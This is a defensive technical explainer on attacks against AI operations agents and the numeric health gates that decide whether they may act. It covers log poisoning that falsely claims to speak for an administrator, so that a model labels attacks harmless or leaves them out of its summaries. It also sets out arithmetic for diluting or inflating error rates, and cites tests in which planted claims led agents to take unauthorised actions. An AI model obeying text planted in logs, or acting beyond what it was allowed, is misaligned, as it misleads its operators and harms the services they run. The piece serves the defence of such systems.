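In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested whether attackers could hide an attack from an AI security analyst. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, 120 attack records in each test. When the records included text that falsely claimed to speak for a security administrator, the model labelled 68% of the attacks harmless. This fell to 15% when the prompt marked the log's contents as untrusted data.

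Summaries were easier to corrupt than labels. Text that imitated the log's formatting made the model leave out or play down the attack in 96% of cases. The three defences tested lowered this rate to between 27% and 75%. A health gate that relies on a model's summary of the logs could have the same weakness, although these tests used security records, not signs of a failing service.

A gate that reads only numbers can't fall for false claims, but an outsider can still dilute an error rate. Suppose that a shop receives 10,000 requests a minute and 700 of them fail. The error rate is 7%, so a gate with a 5% limit closes. If an attacker adds 4,100 successful requests for the home page, the rate falls to:

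700 ÷ 14,100 ≈ 4.96%

The gate would open even though just as many customers were having trouble. The gate could avoid this by measuring payments separately, because the attacker would then have to make many successful payments to lower the failure rate.

### Making a healthy system look faulty

In the AIOpsDoom tests, an alert went off when an application recorded more than 100 errors in a minute. Requests for missing pages counted as errors, so an outsider could set off the alert on a working application with fewer than two requests a second. A gate that depended on this alert would then have stopped agents unnecessarily. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* lists "denial of workflow" among attackers' possible goals. The term includes keeping operations staff from diagnosing and fixing problems.

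An error rate is harder to push up than an error count, at least on a busy service. Suppose that a service normally receives 60,000 requests a minute, all successful, and its gate closes at 5%. The number of bad requests (x) that an attacker needs is:

x ÷ (60,000 + x) = 5%, so x ≈ 3,160 a minute

That is about 53 a second. A quiet service with 600 requests a minute would need only 32 bad requests a minute.

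Leaving requests for missing pages out of the health signal would block the simplest version of this attack, since a service that rejects such a request is working correctly. But the signal could then miss a faulty deployment that removes real product pages, so outside checks should cover the important ones.

A gate could also count affected customers instead of failed requests, so one person who sent 3,000 bad requests would count only once. Attackers can open new accounts, so the gate could give more weight to customers who have bought something before.

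### AIOpsShield removes users' text

Pasquini and colleagues propose a defence called AIOpsShield, which removes text supplied by users before the agent reads the telemetry. It has two stages:

1. Before the agent goes into service, AIOpsShield sends the application test requests that contain a unique marker. It then searches the logs, metrics and traces for the marker to find out which fields outsiders can fill. A language model helps write templates that recognise these fields.
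2. When the agent later requests telemetry, AIOpsShield replaces the contents of those fields with neutral labels, such as "User#12". The same value always gets the same label, so the agent can still tell whether one user or many had a problem. Engineers can still read the original records.

With AIOpsShield in place, none of the AIOpsDoom attacks succeeded. To measure its effect on normal work, the researchers ran 12 tasks three times each. The agent succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without AIOpsShield and 17 of 36 with it.

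That is encouraging, but the test could easily have missed a drop in performance. The agent failed every run of five tasks in both conditions, so those tasks couldn't show a drop. The test also used faults that an agent could diagnose without users' text, such as a wrong port number. If a checkout crashed whenever a customer's name contained an apostrophe, the agent would see that User#12 and User#31 had failed but not what their names had in common. It could ask an engineer to look at the original text.

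AIOpsShield depends on finding every field that outsiders can fill and on telemetry that is regular enough for templates to match. A new release can add a log message that no template covers, so a team whose agents make 50 changes a day would need to repeat the first stage often. AIOpsShield also doesn't protect against false text from other sources, such as a compromised tool. The researchers reran their original attacks, so the results don't show how well the defence would work against an attacker who looked for gaps in the templates.

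AIOpsShield doesn't help a gate that reads only numbers, because replacing a username with a label doesn't change the number of errors. An outsider could still close the gate by sending bad requests.

Manivannan and Alharthi suggest a milder approach that keeps users' text but separates it from the fields the cloud provider fills in. The system would shorten the text, mark it as data and never use it to link events. Their prototype doesn't yet do most of this. In Pandey and Bhujang's tests, marking text as untrusted cut the average success rate of attacks only from 26.6% to 17.3%, so removing the text looks safer where the agent doesn't need it.

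### Comparing metrics, traces and logs

A gate can also check whether different kinds of telemetry agree. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* proposes turning the metrics, traces and logs into comparable figures and measuring the discrepancy between them (d). The readings are consistent if:

d(metrics, traces, logs) ≤ δ

The team sets the limit δ in advance, using data it knows to be clean. Suppose the limit is two percentage points, and the metrics show 1% of requests failing, the traces 1.5% and the logs 6%. The largest gap is five points, so the gate would look for more evidence or give agents less autonomy.

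The consistency check works best when an attacker can change only one source, for example by adding false entries to a log. But the survey notes that related sources can agree and still be wrong. In a flood of bad requests, for example, each request really fails, so all three sources record the failure and the check passes. To detect the flood, the gate needs evidence that the attacker's requests don't affect, such as regular test purchases. The survey proposes the consistency check but doesn't test it.

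An attacker could also change a reading in steps too small to notice. *Defense-in-Depth at the Perception-Reasoning Interface of LLM-Centric Agentic UAV Swarms* (2026) considers drones that report their remaining energy. If a check allows an error of 2% at each step, ten errors of 1.5% in the same direction could add up to 15%. The design also checks the total change over a longer period. A health gate could do the same with any reading it can predict from earlier ones.

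### Recording where a reading came from

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) proposes that the software running an agent should record the source of everything the agent reads. Each record includes a trust label and a hash of the content, which is a short code that changes if the content does. It also includes the previous record's hash, so altering an old record would create a detectable mismatch with the next one. The agent can't edit these records.

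The software has to label each reading's source itself, because an outsider can write a false source into a log. In a study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, one planted line got past a simple source check in most of the cases the check would otherwise have caught. Linking each reading to the tool call that fetched it solved the problem.

The label must also stay attached when agents summarise what they have read. Suppose one agent finds a planted explanation in a log and tells a repair agent, "The database needs an older version." Without a label, this looks like the first agent's own conclusion. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which stored claims lost the limits on their use in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. This led to unauthorised actions, which storing a label with each claim prevented.

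A good record can show that an error count came from the shop's own load balancer, but not that real customers caused the errors. Similarly, the alerts that start AWS's operations agent carry a cryptographic signature, which lets the agent reject messages from unknown senders, but a genuine monitoring tool would also sign an alert that an attacker had set off. AWS makes customers responsible for connecting only trustworthy data sources. That is difficult for a public website, since any visitor can add to its logs.

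### How quickly should a gate close?

A gate that closes quickly protects a failing service sooner but gives attackers an easy way to stop the defenders' agents. Suppose that the busy service's gate closes when at least 5% of requests fail in every minute of a set period:

| Gate closes after | Bad requests needed to close it | Time agents can keep changing a failing service |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bad minute | 3,160 | 1 minute |
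| 10 bad minutes | 31,600 | 10 minutes |

The slower gate forces the attacker to send ten times as many requests, but someone who controls many computers can easily send 53 a second. It also leaves the service unprotected for nine more minutes in every real outage.

A long wait before reopening protects against intermittent faults, but it also lets an attacker keep the gate closed with even fewer requests. If the faster gate stays closed until there have been 30 healthy minutes in a row, a one-minute burst every half hour would keep it closed nearly all day. That takes about 152,000 requests, or fewer than two a second on average.

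Changing the delay reduces one risk but increases the other. It is better to base the response on how easily an outsider could have caused the reading. If the public error rate is high but test purchases and regular customers' payments are succeeding, the gate could require an engineer's approval for deployments. If those are failing too, it could block deployments. An attacker could still flood engineers with approval requests, so the gate would need a limit on the queue like the one Devineni proposes.

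The right balance also depends on the agent's job. A gate that closes quickly suits agents that add new features. It is riskier for agents that block hostile traffic or install security patches, because an attacker could trigger it to delay the patch for a hole they were about to use. No published case seems to show this, but the parts of the attack are simple. The exception for urgent fixes, which requires a person's approval, should therefore cover these agents.

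That exception makes a defensive agent a more attractive target for false advice, so it should have only a short list of permitted actions and should read logs only after a system like AIOpsShield has removed the users' text.
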